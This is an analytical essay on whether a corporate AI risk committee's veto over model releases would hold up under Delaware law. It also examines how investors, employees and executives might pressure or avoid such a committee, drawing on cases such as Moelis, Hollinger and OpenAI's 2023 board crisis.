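Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*§ 141. Board of directors*) gives the directors control of the company's management unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Section 141(c) lets them delegate most of their powers to committees. A committee can't amend the bylaws or approve a merger in the board's place, but it can decide on product releases if the board authorizes it to.

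A board can normally revoke a power it has delegated. If the veto exists only in a board resolution, the six directors can repeal that resolution and approve the release, and a court would probably treat Tuesday's vote as having done both.

A resolution that only the committee could repeal would be no safer. In Quickturn v. Shapiro (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that would have stopped newly elected directors from using one of their powers for six months. It held that such a limit on a board's authority must be in the charter.

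Bylaws are a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and voting. Stockholders can amend them, and most charters let directors amend them too, in which case the six directors need only one more vote. If only the stockholders can amend them, Wednesday's launch breaks a bylaw. The company would then argue that the bylaw is invalid, because section 141(a) allows exceptions in the statute or the charter and doesn't mention bylaws. In CA v. AFSCME (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court distinguished bylaws that regulate how directors reach decisions from bylaws that dictate the decisions. A court could put a rule requiring a committee's consent in either category.

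A safer bylaw would use section 141(b), which allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority for board decisions. If releasing a model the committee had refused took eight votes out of nine, the six directors would not have enough votes. The committee would have no veto, but any two of its members could block the release by voting against it.

A controlling stockholder can also use bylaws against a committee. Through a holding company, Conrad Black controlled most of the votes in Hollinger International, which published the Chicago Sun-Times and the Daily Telegraph. In late 2003 Black promised to support the board's search for buyers or investors, then secretly negotiated the sale of his holding company to the Barclay brothers. When the board formed a committee to respond, Black used his votes to pass bylaws that abolished it and required unanimous board votes on important decisions,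 which gave him a veto.

The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, decided the case in Hollinger International v. Black (2004). The judge, Leo Strine, found that the statute allowed stockholders to abolish a committee through the bylaws. He struck down Black's bylaws anyway because Black had adopted them for an inequitable purpose, to complete a deal he had reached by breaking his promises and misleading the other directors. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2005.

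A risk committee could rely on Hollinger if a controlling chief executive hid test results from the board and then abolished the committee to release a model. Its case would be much weaker against the six directors in the hypothetical, who acted openly and may sincerely think the committee is too cautious.

### The Moelis litigation

Whether a court would enforce the other three ways of writing a veto depends heavily on a dispute over the investment bank Moelis & Company. When the bank sold shares to the public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that the agreement was meant to keep him in control afterwards. The board needed his holding entity's approval for 18 kinds of action, including adopting the annual budget, appointing or removing senior officers, and entering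 a new line of business that required more than $20 million.

A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, held that the 18 requirements together violated section 141(a). He asked whether they took away, in a very substantial way, the directors' duty to use their own best judgment in managing the company. An ordinary commercial contract can restrict a company without raising this problem, but Laster saw the founder's agreement as part of the company's internal governance. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the decision cast doubt on thousands of stockholder agreements.

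Delaware's legislature responded that summer with section 122(18). Despite section 141(a), a company may now promise a current or future stockholder that it won't take specified actions without the consent of named people or bodies. Those people can include directors, so the section seems wide enough to cover a committee. A promise is still unenforceable if it would be unlawful in the company's charter. The section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

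On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor, reversed Laster's decision (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The pension fund had sued nine years after the bank signed the agreement. The court held that this was too late under laches, a doctrine that bars claims after an unreasonable delay. It did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a).

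Laches can bar a challenge to a voidable agreement, which has effect until someone successfully challenges it, but not to a void one, which never had any legal effect. The Supreme Court decided that the founder's agreement was at most voidable, because the bank could lawfully have put each of the 18 requirements in its charter.

In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) inferred from the ruling that a charter could require someone's consent even for detailed management decisions, restrict any of the board's core powers, and adjust the directors' fiduciary duties. The ruling had reversed his own decision, and the Supreme Court may yet interpret it more narrowly.

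### Charters, contracts and shares

If a charter can require a founder's consent to the annual budget, it can very probably require a committee's consent to a model's release. With the veto in the charter, the six directors have no authority to approve Wednesday's launch. They also can't amend the charter alone, because an amendment normally needs a board resolution and then approval from holders of a majority of the shares.

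That may not take long, because a few investors who favour the launch may hold a majority of the votes in a private company, and they can act by written consent within days unless the charter forbids it. A charter can require more than a simple majority to change the veto, but Laster points out that no Delaware charter can make itself unamendable.

A contract is harder to change, because each party normally has to agree. Section 122(18) protects a new contract with a stockholder, and laches may protect an old one. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder in practice for stockholders to argue that a provision is invalid in all circumstances.

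Shareholders may still object to how a company applies such an agreement. In May 2026 the Supreme Court considered a similar agreement at the insurance group BRP. According to *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026), the plaintiff conceded that it was too late to challenge the agreement as a whole but wanted to keep pursuing complaints about how the company had applied it. The court held that she had waited too long and sent the case back only to settle her lawyers' fee.

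A new contract with someone who owns no shares has neither protection. Schuett and colleagues suggested that an AI company could contract with a separate organisation to act as its ethics board. If the contract gave that organisation a veto over releases, a stockholder could sue promptly and repeat the argument that Laster accepted in 2024 and the Supreme Court never rejected. The company could greatly reduce this risk by giving the organisation some shares, because section 122(18) sets no minimum holding.

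The wording of the contract matters as much as its validity. Goosehead Insurance had promised its founders that it would get their approval for major decisions as long as they owned at least 10 per cent of its shares. It settled a stockholder's lawsuit by adding an exception, known as a fiduciary out, that lets the board go ahead without approval if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this, usually after giving the founders notice and a hearing. The founders can ask a court to decide whether the determination was reasonable.

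If the contract in the hypothetical had a fiduciary out, the six directors would say that their duty to the stockholders required them to release a valuable product. A court might disagree, but it would review their reasons after the launch. A contract intended to create a binding veto should therefore omit the fiduciary out, or at least suspend the release until a court has ruled.

The company could also create a special class of shares whose holder must consent to each release, and give the shares to a trust or nonprofit. Because the terms of the shares are part of the charter, the directors can't override them. A charter amendment that took away the class's rights would need the class's approval, so ordinary investors couldn't remove the veto by outvoting the holder. Under Delaware law, a merger can also change the charter, so the terms should require the holder's consent to any merger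 that would do so.

The holder of the shares then has the veto, and would need its own committee and technical staff. If the company wants its directors to decide instead, the special class could elect the risk committee's members, and the charter could give those members extra votes on releases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already elects directors through a special class of shares, but those directors have no special vote on models.

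### Committees that can say no

Delaware courts have long experience with committees that can refuse a controlling stockholder's offer to buy out the other stockholders. Because the controller has an interest in paying too little, courts used to make the controller or the directors show that the price and the process were fair. In Kahn v. M&F Worldwide (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court offered controllers an easier alternative. Ronald Perelman's holding company, which owned 43 per cent of M&F Worldwide and wanted the rest, had promised from the start not to proceed without the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders.

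The court held that judges should defer to a deal if the committee was free to choose its own advisers, could say no definitively, and negotiated with care, and if the other stockholders were properly informed and not coerced. These are good standards for an AI risk committee, especially the right to hire advisers who don't depend on the executives.

The doctrine doesn't make a committee's refusal binding by itself. A controller who goes around the committee loses the court's deference and has to defend the deal's fairness, but may accept that legal risk.

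In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation law so that most deals with a controller need approval from only the committee or the other stockholders, not both, for full legal protection. This makes the committee's approval more valuable but its refusal less decisive. The committee must have at least two disinterested directors and express authority to negotiate and reject the deal. If it rejects the deal, the controller can still seek the stockholders' approval or try to prove that the terms are fair. Buyouts that take a company private still need both approvals for full protection.

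Neither version of the law would help much in the hypothetical. These rules protect stockholders from a controller with a conflicting interest, but all the stockholders may gain from releasing a dangerous model. The chief executive might have a personal conflict, such as a large bonus that depends on the launch, but the six other directors could usually approve the release without having that conflict themselves.

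### Oversight is not obedience

Stockholders sometimes sue directors for failing to supervise a company. In the Caremark decision of 1996, the Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, including breaches of the law. Directors are also liable if they knowingly ignore warnings. Judges have called these claims among the hardest in company law to win.

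Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to oversee safety where a company's product can kill people. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue because the complaint described a board with no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. An AI developer whose board never discussed dangerous capabilities would be in a similar position.

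The board in the hypothetical would not breach the duties described in Caremark and Marchand, which require directors to inform themselves and respond in good faith. The company had a risk committee, the committee reported its concerns, and the full board considered them before it voted. A board can meet both requirements and still reject its committee's advice. Having the committee may even help the six directors defend themselves.

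Directors who overrode a veto would be in more trouble if the committee had warned that the release was illegal. Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly cause it to break the law, even if doing so is profitable. California's SB 53 penalises developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. If a company's framework required the committee's approval for each model release, ignoring a refusal could break that law as well as an internal rule. A company could therefore strengthen a veto by putting it in the framework, though executives who control the framework could later take it out.

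Oversight claims also come too late to stop a release. Boeing's directors faced one after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and in 2021 they settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The prospect of such a claim may make directors more careful, but it doesn't give the committee a way to block a release.

### Who could sue, and how fast

The committee's members are the first to know about the breach, but they may be unable to sue. In Schoon v. Smith (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director who owns no stock can't bring a claim on the company's behalf just because he is a director. The charter or contract should therefore authorise the committee to go to court in the company's name and to hire lawyers at the company's expense. Otherwise its members would have to find a stockholder willing to act.

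Stockholders can sue over a breach of the charter, but they have to find out about it first. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must give its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least every two years. Under the Delaware Code, its charter can require it to issue the statement more often and to publish it. Even a monthly statement might arrive after a two-day launch was over.

A stockholder could also argue that releasing the model violated the balancing duty that section 365 places on a PBC's directors. Few stockholders qualify to sue, because the Delaware Code's *§ 367. Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a)* (2023) requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2 per cent of the shares together. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026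 as $852 billion. At that valuation, a listing would lower the threshold from about $17 billion worth of shares to $2 million.

A suit would still be hard to win. Section 365 protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Under the section, directors also owe no duty to members of the public just because those people would benefit from the company's stated purpose. A hospital that feared an attack with the new model couldn't sue to enforce the balance, though it might have a claim under other laws if it suffered harm.

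A nonprofit parent with a contractual veto is better placed to enforce it, because it can sue for breach of its own contract and doesn't have to argue about how directors balanced competing interests. It could ask for damages, but it would struggle to put a price on an increased risk to the public, and the company might decide that the launch was worth more than the damages. The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in the contract that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that a court may order the company to comply.

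An attorney general can sue if a charity is involved, as Delaware's and California's could over OpenAI's nonprofit. Neither has the same general authority over the safety decisions of a public benefit corporation without a nonprofit parent, such as Anthropic.

In every case the plaintiff would need an emergency order. The judge would ask whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and whether stopping the release would do more harm than allowing it. A written refusal from the committee that named a specific danger would help the plaintiff on the second and third questions. The plaintiff usually also has to post a bond to compensate the company if the order proves mistaken. If a month's delay would cost the company $100 million, a small stockholder may not be able to afford the bond.

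In Hollinger, the Court of Chancery ruled about a month after Black changed the bylaws, and in an emergency it can issue a temporary order within a day or two. Even that may be too slow, because the chief executive in the hypothetical needed only from Tuesday to Wednesday. A judge can still order the model's withdrawal and limit further harm if it runs on the company's own servers, but an injunction comes too late if the company has published the weights.

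A waiting period would solve part of this problem. The charter or contract could require the company to wait ten days after any refusal before releasing the model, and to notify whoever has the right to sue. A violation would be easy to prove because a judge wouldn't have to assess the model.

### OpenAI's clause, contract and memorandum

OpenAI uses several of these methods, but they protect the nonprofit's control of the PBC rather than the veto over releases. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint the PBC's directors and refuse certain changes to the charter. The memorandum with the California Attorney General lists what needs the nonprofit's approval, including selling important assets, creating new voting shares, and changing Class N rights through a merger. Releasing a model is not on the list, so the veto over releases depends mainly on the contract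 between the nonprofit and the PBC.

The charter clause that makes the mission the only consideration in safety decisions supports the contract but doesn't replace it. The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a). If Laster is right that a charter can adjust directors' duties, the clause is probably valid. An investor who lost money from a halted release might argue that section 365 requires every PBC to weigh stockholders' interests, and that a charter can't remove a mandatory duty. Delaware's courts don't appear to have decided this.

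To enforce the clause, a court would need evidence of the directors' real reasons, such as minutes showing that they approved a launch to please investors.

If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) refused to approve a model's release and the PBC released it anyway with its own board's support, the PBC would probably breach the contract. Section 122(18) should protect the contract, because the nonprofit is a stockholder and the memorandum called for the contract after the section took effect. The nonprofit could also sue under section 365, because it owns far more than the required 2 per cent of the PBC.

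But the nonprofit's directors would normally decide whether to sue, and most of them also sit on the PBC's board. Directors who had just approved the release would have to vote to sue their own company. They could instead have the nonprofit consent to the release, unless the contract reserves that decision to the SSC.

The attorneys general would then be the most likely to act. Under the California memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the nonprofit can't terminate the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over other safety failures, so its attorney general is evidently willing to go to court.

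Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, however, so a judge could more easily order the nonprofit to enforce its contract or use its control of the PBC than order the PBC itself to obey it. The attorney general might have more influence by threatening to reopen the restructuring, because he agreed not to object to it on condition that OpenAI's statements were accurate, and he reserved his rights.

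The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a reduction in Class N rights, and the period doesn't start until the notice is complete. The memorandum requires only "advance notice" of a material change to the SSC's authority and doesn't specify how many days. A notice sent the evening before a launch might satisfy that requirement but would leave the attorney general almost no time to respond.

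As long as the contract is private, outsiders can't tell whether it covers training or what happens under it if the SSC doesn't respond. They also don't know whether the nonprofit's full board can waive a refusal, whether the SSC can sue on its own, whether the attorney general can enforce the contract directly, or which court would hear the case.

The contract might also contain a fiduciary out like Goosehead's. At most companies, directors could use one to argue that their duty to stockholders required a launch. OpenAI's directors would find this harder, because the charter clause bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. They would have to argue that the mission itself required them to release a model that the nonprofit's safety committee had blocked.

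## How a veto holds up against chief executives and investors

A court can't keep a committee from giving in to pressure, though it can stop the company from ignoring the committee's refusal. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors lawfully dismissed their chief executive and took him back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A delayed product is unlikely to provoke a revolt that large, but fear of a smaller one could keep a committee from refusing the release its company wants most.

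The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Refusing a major release can cost investors billions of dollars.
2. Investors, employees and the chief executive can respond by withholding money or leaving.
3. Committee members know this before they vote.
4. They will therefore approve the releases that matter most, whatever the rules allow.

### Who can afford to carry out a threat

A refusal at one of the largest developers could easily cost billions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, an increase of about $5.2 billion in three months (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If a refused release had delayed a fifth of that growth by one quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $1 billion in revenue. Shareholders could lose much more. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s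 IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026), so a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost them $17.5 billion.

It is less clear that investors would carry out a threat to withhold money. AI developers do depend on them. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported Altman's 2026 testimony that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* suggested that Anthropic might be hurrying to go public because it needed cash. But Mowshowitz calculated from the company's filing that it already had $131 billion on hand and had taken in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. A company in that position could survive a three-month delay without new money, but probably not a long loss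 of investors' confidence.

Withholding money also hurts the investor. Suppose an investor owns 10 per cent of a company worth $200 billion, and a delay reduces that value by $5 billion, so the investor loses $500 million. If the investor then withdraws promised funding and the company's value falls by another $40 billion, it loses a further $4 billion. It might threaten to withdraw in the hope that directors will give way, but carrying out the threat would leave it worse off.

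This changes if the investor can hire the company's staff, because it can recover much of what it loses. Employees also lose less by leaving than investors do, if another employer wants to hire them. OpenAI's directors faced both problems in 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Two were executives on the other side of the dispute, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. On 16 November these four signed a decision to dismiss Altman. They announced it the next day, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

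The directors had the legal power to do this. No investor had a seat on the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote.

Several of those involved testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said that concerns from Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had added materially to the board's own. McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events", Piedmont Exedra reported. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Altman refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice.

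McCauley had believed that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. It depended, she said, on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed.

The directors gave staff little explanation beyond their short announcement. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The board made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside the company. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging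 a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The directors then agreed to Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley lost their seats as a result. Sutskever also left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and OpenAI later put him on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience.

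Campbell had signed the employees' letter herself. She told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. Her testimony suggests that not all the staff who signed were choosing money over caution. Her concern is also a harder problem for a committee, because even directors who care only about safety may give in if standing firm would send the researchers to a less careful company.

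### What carries over to a delayed release

Removing a chief executive is much more drastic than delaying a product. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, it gave employees a leader to follow and threatened their share sale, and the removal had no end date. If a committee delays a model by two months for more tests, everyone, including the chief executive, keeps their job. The committee can also point to a test result, which is easier to explain to staff than a judgement about someone's honesty.

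An indefinite refusal would be more like the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when most employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman. If the committee blocked the company's main model while rivals released theirs, employees might decide that the company had no future. A chief executive could make matters worse by threatening to resign, because the dispute would then become one over who leads the company.

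Stronger legal language would not have saved the 2023 decision, because the directors reversed it themselves. A rule that only the committee can lift a refusal has the same weakness, because it directs all the pressure at the committee's members.

In 2023 the four directors either underestimated the pressure or thought that dismissing Altman was worth the risk. Anyone joining a risk committee today knows what happened to them and can foresee the same pressure. But the sceptical conclusion holds only if members also fear a revolt more than they fear approving a dangerous model, and a member with no shares may lose very little from a delay. The SSC twice requested a delay, which shows that directors will sometimes hold up a release, though perhaps only when it costs the company little.

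### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Commercial pressure can also weaken the rule a committee applies, long before anyone has to refuse a release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause and changed key safety objectives from firm commitments to public goals, according to *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous critique of the company. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

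Besides its argument about less careful rivals setting the pace, Anthropic said some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry, as the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) noted. For example, one company might be unable to protect its models from a foreign government's best hackers without outside help. If it had promised to wait for that protection, it might have to wait indefinitely.

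*Longitudinal review* calls the change "policy drift under competitive pressure". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI more broadly of "gambling with our lives". The reasoning is also a problem because every developer can say it would stop if the others did, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer a general pause.

The critics are right that the pledge lost much of its value. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are going ahead, since that is when a company is most tempted to continue. But Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little good, which would make the original promise a mistake. Neither side can test its claim, because no leading developer has stopped for long while the others continued.

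There is no public evidence that investors demanded the change, so the episode shows how competition can loosen a safety rule, not how investors can defeat a veto. A committee with a veto over the policy could have kept the old wording, but only if its members rejected the argument about rivals. If they accepted it, they would have approved the new policy without being threatened.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made what sounds like a stronger promise. He said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. But Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that, apart from accepting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If the speech and the filing conflict, a committee can rely on the speech much less than on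 a written rule.

### Pressure after a stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for its own listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans.

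Public shareholders are in one respect easier to resist than private backers. A private backer can refuse to fund the next round, but a public shareholder who dislikes a veto can usually only sell to someone else, which takes no cash out of the company. Anthropic's public shareholders also have little power to replace its directors. Under the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public shareholders would have no voice and have to trust the founders to do the right thing.

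Once a company's shares are publicly traded, the financial cost of a veto can show in the share price within minutes. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reason to press the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

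Employees may feel the fall in price more than anyone. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A 5 per cent fall would cost the average employee $2.2 million on paper, although the shares are surely not spread evenly. Even staff who would never resign over a two-month delay might resent the committee that caused it.

Anthropic's employees may also have a formal way to act on resentment of a veto. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, but the company can dissolve the trust if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of shareholder votes supports the change. Tallarita pointed out that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether a model was safe. Employees might then be able to vote against the trust instead of having to threaten to leave, as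 OpenAI's employees did in 2023. However, any one co-founder could prevent the dissolution by refusing to agree.

### Protecting the committee's members

The most useful protection is control over who joins and leaves the committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees who elect most of the board have no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes them good candidates to choose a risk committee's members. Even their choice of directors has limits, though. One of the four can't take a seat or lose it without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control, as Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explained.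 The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

Fixed terms slow any attempt to replace a committee. If five members serve staggered five-year terms, with one leaving each year, a chief executive who controls every appointment needs more than two years to install a majority. Anthropic plans staggered three-year terms for its whole board, but only after most of its founders have left. A member who hopes for a second term may vote to please whoever grants it, so a single long term is safer.

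Paying committee members a fixed fee instead of shares removes one reason to give in to the chief executive or investors. A member with $5 million of shares loses $500,000 if a refusal lowers the share price by 10 per cent. Members on a fixed fee may still have other reasons to give in, such as friendship with the chief executive or the hope of a seat on another technology company's board.

The committee needs its own lawyers and technical staff before a dispute begins, because the company's lawyers may take instructions from the chief executive. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether its nonprofit board had separate counsel. Good advisers would help members judge whether a threat was serious, but executives could still deny the advisers work or information unless the committee controlled their budget and access.

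Publishing a refusal would make it harder to withdraw quietly. It would also let the committee explain its reasons to staff before they heard the chief executive's version, something OpenAI's directors failed to do. The committee could announce the refusal within two days, with a short reason and the conditions for approval. Even a short notice might move the share price, and a detailed one could reveal a weakness to attackers.

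The committee could send the details of a refusal to a regulator instead. If the committee later changed its mind, the regulator could ask what new evidence had persuaded it, but could do little more without a legal power to stop the release. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general of material changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but a duty to report each refusal would give earlier warning of trouble.

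Investors can also accept the veto in writing before they invest. They could promise not to sue over a refusal, not to vote to remove the committee members responsible, and not to withhold money they had already committed. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Investors who paid less because they expected costly safety decisions would have weaker grounds to complain about those decisions.

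A warning alone has not stopped investors from applying pressure. Before 2023, OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money in the spirit of a donation, but its backers still pressed for Altman's return. A written promise can bind investors over money they have already agreed to provide, but nobody can make them fund the next training run.

### When a chief executive wants the veto

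Some chief executives may want the committee's help in saying no, although sceptics treat them as its opponents. Altman recently described competition between AI developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and said the moment called for more caution. A chief executive who thinks a model needs another month of tests may find it hard to tell investors so, particularly if a rival has just launched.

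If the committee has a binding veto, the chief executive can tell investors that the decision belongs to someone else. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede. If investors know that the chief executive can't release a model, they gain nothing by pressing for its release. This works only if the chief executive has no way around the committee. The veto also shifts the pressure to the committee's members, who then need the protections even more.

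Employees can support a veto too. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought its safety practices were too weak, and others might leave if executives forced a committee to withdraw a veto. There would probably be fewer of them than the 750 who supported Altman, but safety researchers might be especially hard to replace.

Small refusals can also make larger ones easier. If a committee regularly holds back a release for a week or two until staff fix a specific fault, managers can plan for the delays, and customers and investors learn that a delay doesn't mean the company is in crisis. The members also get practice in explaining a refusal and working out which threats are empty. The two delays the SSC requested may have begun to build this authority. A committee that had never refused anything would have to do all this for the first time over its company's most valuable model.

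If refusals become routine, executives may accept a two-week delay because they are confident of approval afterwards, and committee members may come to see a short delay as the most they can ask for. The committee can guard against this by withholding approval until the fault is fixed and promising no release date. If the fix takes six months, the refusal lasts that long, and members don't have to vote for a longer delay while investors are watching.

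## How a veto can be avoided without being overruled

Executives who expect a refusal can go ahead without overruling the committee if they keep the question from reaching it in a form it can refuse. The committee keeps its legal powers and its members keep their seats, but a court has no refusal to enforce.

A company can avoid a committee's veto without overruling it in at least seven ways. It can classify a decision as one that needs no review, or move it to another company or reviewer. It can split a large decision into small ones, control what the committee learns, or give the committee too little time. It can also change the measure or threshold that triggers a review, or leave the committee short of members or staff. Most of these can also happen by accident when people are in a hurry.

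### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In a letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft at first denied the test had happened, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

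Microsoft had access to the model and its own customers to try it on, so it could start without waiting for the board's answer, and nobody overruled the board. A partner that can run the model can likewise bypass a committee whose veto binds only the developer. Researchers can also avoid a veto by changing reviewers, for example by taking a study to a commercial review board they expect to be quicker or more lenient.

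Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described the India test at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

The trial also covered a later dispute about whether a model needed the board's review at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4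 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The two accounts apparently describe the same episode.

OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Neither point settles whether the model needed a review. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict doesn't settle the question either, because those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

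People at OpenAI could reasonably have disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a new review, because it was a cheaper, updated version of a model the company had already released. But if Murati's account is right, the person who wanted the release also told colleagues what the rules required, and a committee can't refuse a model if executives have already decided that it has no say.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model. But the group answers to the company's leaders, so it offers little protection against a chief executive who wants to avoid a review.

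### Small steps, partial information and short deadlines

Splitting a decision can avoid a veto when reviewers consider each part separately. In the 1960s, Texas planned a highway in San Antonio whose middle section would run through parkland. The federal government approved the two ends first and left the middle for later. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the government couldn't divide the project this way, because building the ends would leave few choices about the middle.

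An AI developer could reach a dangerous capability through a series of updates, each too small to trigger a review. If the company requires a review only for updates that raise a model's score on a test by more than 10 per cent, five updates of 8 per cent each would raise the score by about 47 per cent (1.08⁵ − 1) without one. OpenAI covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address, which should catch the last of these updates. But one of its examples is an incremental update with an "unexpectedly" significant increase in capability, and staff who had expected the increase might argue that this example didn't apply.

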